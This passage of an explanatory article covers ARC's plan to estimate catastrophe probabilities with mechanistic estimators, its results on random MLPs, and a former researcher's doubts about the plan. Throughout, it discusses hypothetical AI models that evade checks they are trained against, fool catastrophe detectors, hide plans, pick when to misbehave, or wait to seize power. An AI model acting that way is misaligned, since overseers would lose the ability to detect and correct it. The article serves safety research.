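3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the network will receive, and estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe.
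4. Train the network to make this estimate smaller.

Let M be the model, D the distribution of inputs, and C a detector that outputs 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The estimator has to find

p = E[C(M(x))] for x drawn from D,

which is the probability of a catastrophe on a random input. The obvious method is to try many inputs and count the catastrophes, but this tells developers little if catastrophes are very rare.

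Knowing the network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that C outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs. ARC points out that about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results. The answer could be badly wrong if the conditions aren't independent, and the record is supposed to provide a good reason to think they are.

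ARC wants the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator must work from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would count the 100 observed outputs and keep the estimate of 0 for all other inputs. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and the estimator can give the right average once it is given that explanation. The rule against extrapolating is meant to protect against a model that behaves well when tested but may not otherwise.

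ARC's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, sets a standard for such estimators. If you average the outputs of N random runs, your expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of a single output. The principle is that for every architecture there is a mechanistic estimator which, given a suitable explanation π of the network, takes about as long as N runs and satisfies

average squared error ≤ V/N.

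The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters. It also can't simply contain the answer, so ARC tests the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the same network. ARC hopes a method that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

This version claims only that a good explanation exists. A second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", also requires a way to find it. For every training algorithm, there must be an explaining algorithm that observes training, takes roughly as long, and produces the explanation π. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so ARC doesn't expect that observing training will make a model easier for humans to read. Another program could use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour.

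Here too, developers would be training against a check, which could teach the model to evade it. ARC's defence is that the estimator should know whatever the model knows, so the model couldn't hide a plan from it. That defence fails if the record misses something. The model might also fool the catastrophe detector itself. ARC hopes to prevent this with anomaly detection, but that work is now mostly on hold.

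### What works so far

ARC's estimators so far work only for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron when its inputs follow a bell curve. A multilayer perceptron is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a basic operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

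Their method starts from the known averages and variances of the inputs and calculates the same statistics for the first layer's activations, then the second layer's, and so on to the output. It never runs an input through the network. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order cumulants, which describe how several activations vary together in ways that a bell curve would not produce. In theory, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width.

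At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest level of detail the researchers tried. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to make the code fast.

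The results on rare events are more relevant to catastrophes. The new method was given about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that much computation, random sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The new method's error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates for training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between them. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

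None of these experiments tests whether watching training helps. The estimator needs no explanation for a random network, because the network has no learned structure to point out. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* makes the same point about similar problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be updating the explanation after each step of gradient descent, which ARC expects to be much harder.

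The present method fails on trained networks because it tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, and training can make particular complicated departures important. The explanation would have to identify which of these to track. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second is trained. It believed it could learn the necessary explanation alongside training, but it had not finished the algorithm that would use that explanation. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its estimators, again for random networks, according to its list of posts.

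A real system also receives inputs that no formula describes, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. The overview would allow developers to learn about these inputs from samples, on the grounds that nothing has optimised the outside world to fool people, as training may have done to the model. It makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. ARC has spent very little time on this problem, or on deciding what the model should be trained to do once the estimator works.

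### Is the plan necessary, and could it work?

The impossibility theorem is about what a clever attacker could build, and it doesn't show that gradient descent would produce the same thing. ARC agrees that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated program with a punctured key. It considers a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since researchers still can't explain most of what trained networks do. But this is much weaker evidence than the theorem, because a network may be hard to read only because nobody has found the right method yet. The probes that Mallen and colleagues tested recovered most of what their quirky models knew, and they would have failed if training had obfuscated those models in the cryptographic sense. But those models were small and had never been trained against a probe.

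The positive theorems are also less reassuring than they look because the trigger is random. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so resampling might not avoid the trigger. A defender who trains a fresh model for comparison may get another deceptive one, since the same kind of training produced the first.

Another objection is that finding the explanation could take as much computation as training the model, which would double the total. ARC calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe", but it is more than the slight increase that ARC's 2021 rules allowed. The record also has to begin when training does, and Matolcsi points out that a company may want to build on a model it trained years earlier. He thinks ARC would accept that this could make the plan unworkable, and that ARC might have to ask the company to start from scratch.

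Matolcsi mainly doubts whether anyone can say what the explanation should explain. When a language model reads "Barack", it predicts "Obama". The full reason involves American political history, but for the network, the pairing is just a fact about its training data. The explaining algorithm should take that fact as given. It must not take "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, because the model could be waiting for a chance to seize power.

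The algorithm also can't just explain as much as possible. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity causes both. An algorithm that looks for the deepest explanation might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches anything related to deception. ARC answers that the explanation only needs to include what the model knows. Matolcsi never understood how to turn this into a definition that a program could use.

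One reply to Matolcsi was that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. It reduces the loss by training the model to memorise some facts and derive others from general rules, without anyone specifying which. A well-designed loss for explanations might similarly accept as basic only what the model treats as basic. Deliberate deception would then need an explanation, because the model derives it from other beliefs and aims. Matolcsi answered that the explaining algorithm has a harder task, because it must always uncover scheming, even when this doesn't help predict the model's performance, while ignoring countless other facts that don't help either.

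A researcher at ARC defended the more modest goal of finding a formal way to explain neural networks, which would probably be useful for something even if the larger plan failed. They later conceded that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with facts learned from data. They still expected this problem to become much more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation, and thought both were worth pursuing in parallel.

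Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, says his colleagues there usually gave its ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero. Both estimates predate the results on random networks. The 2026 overview is more hopeful than Matolcsi. It says that finding good toy examples of structure that an estimator can use would be "a huge win", but that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".
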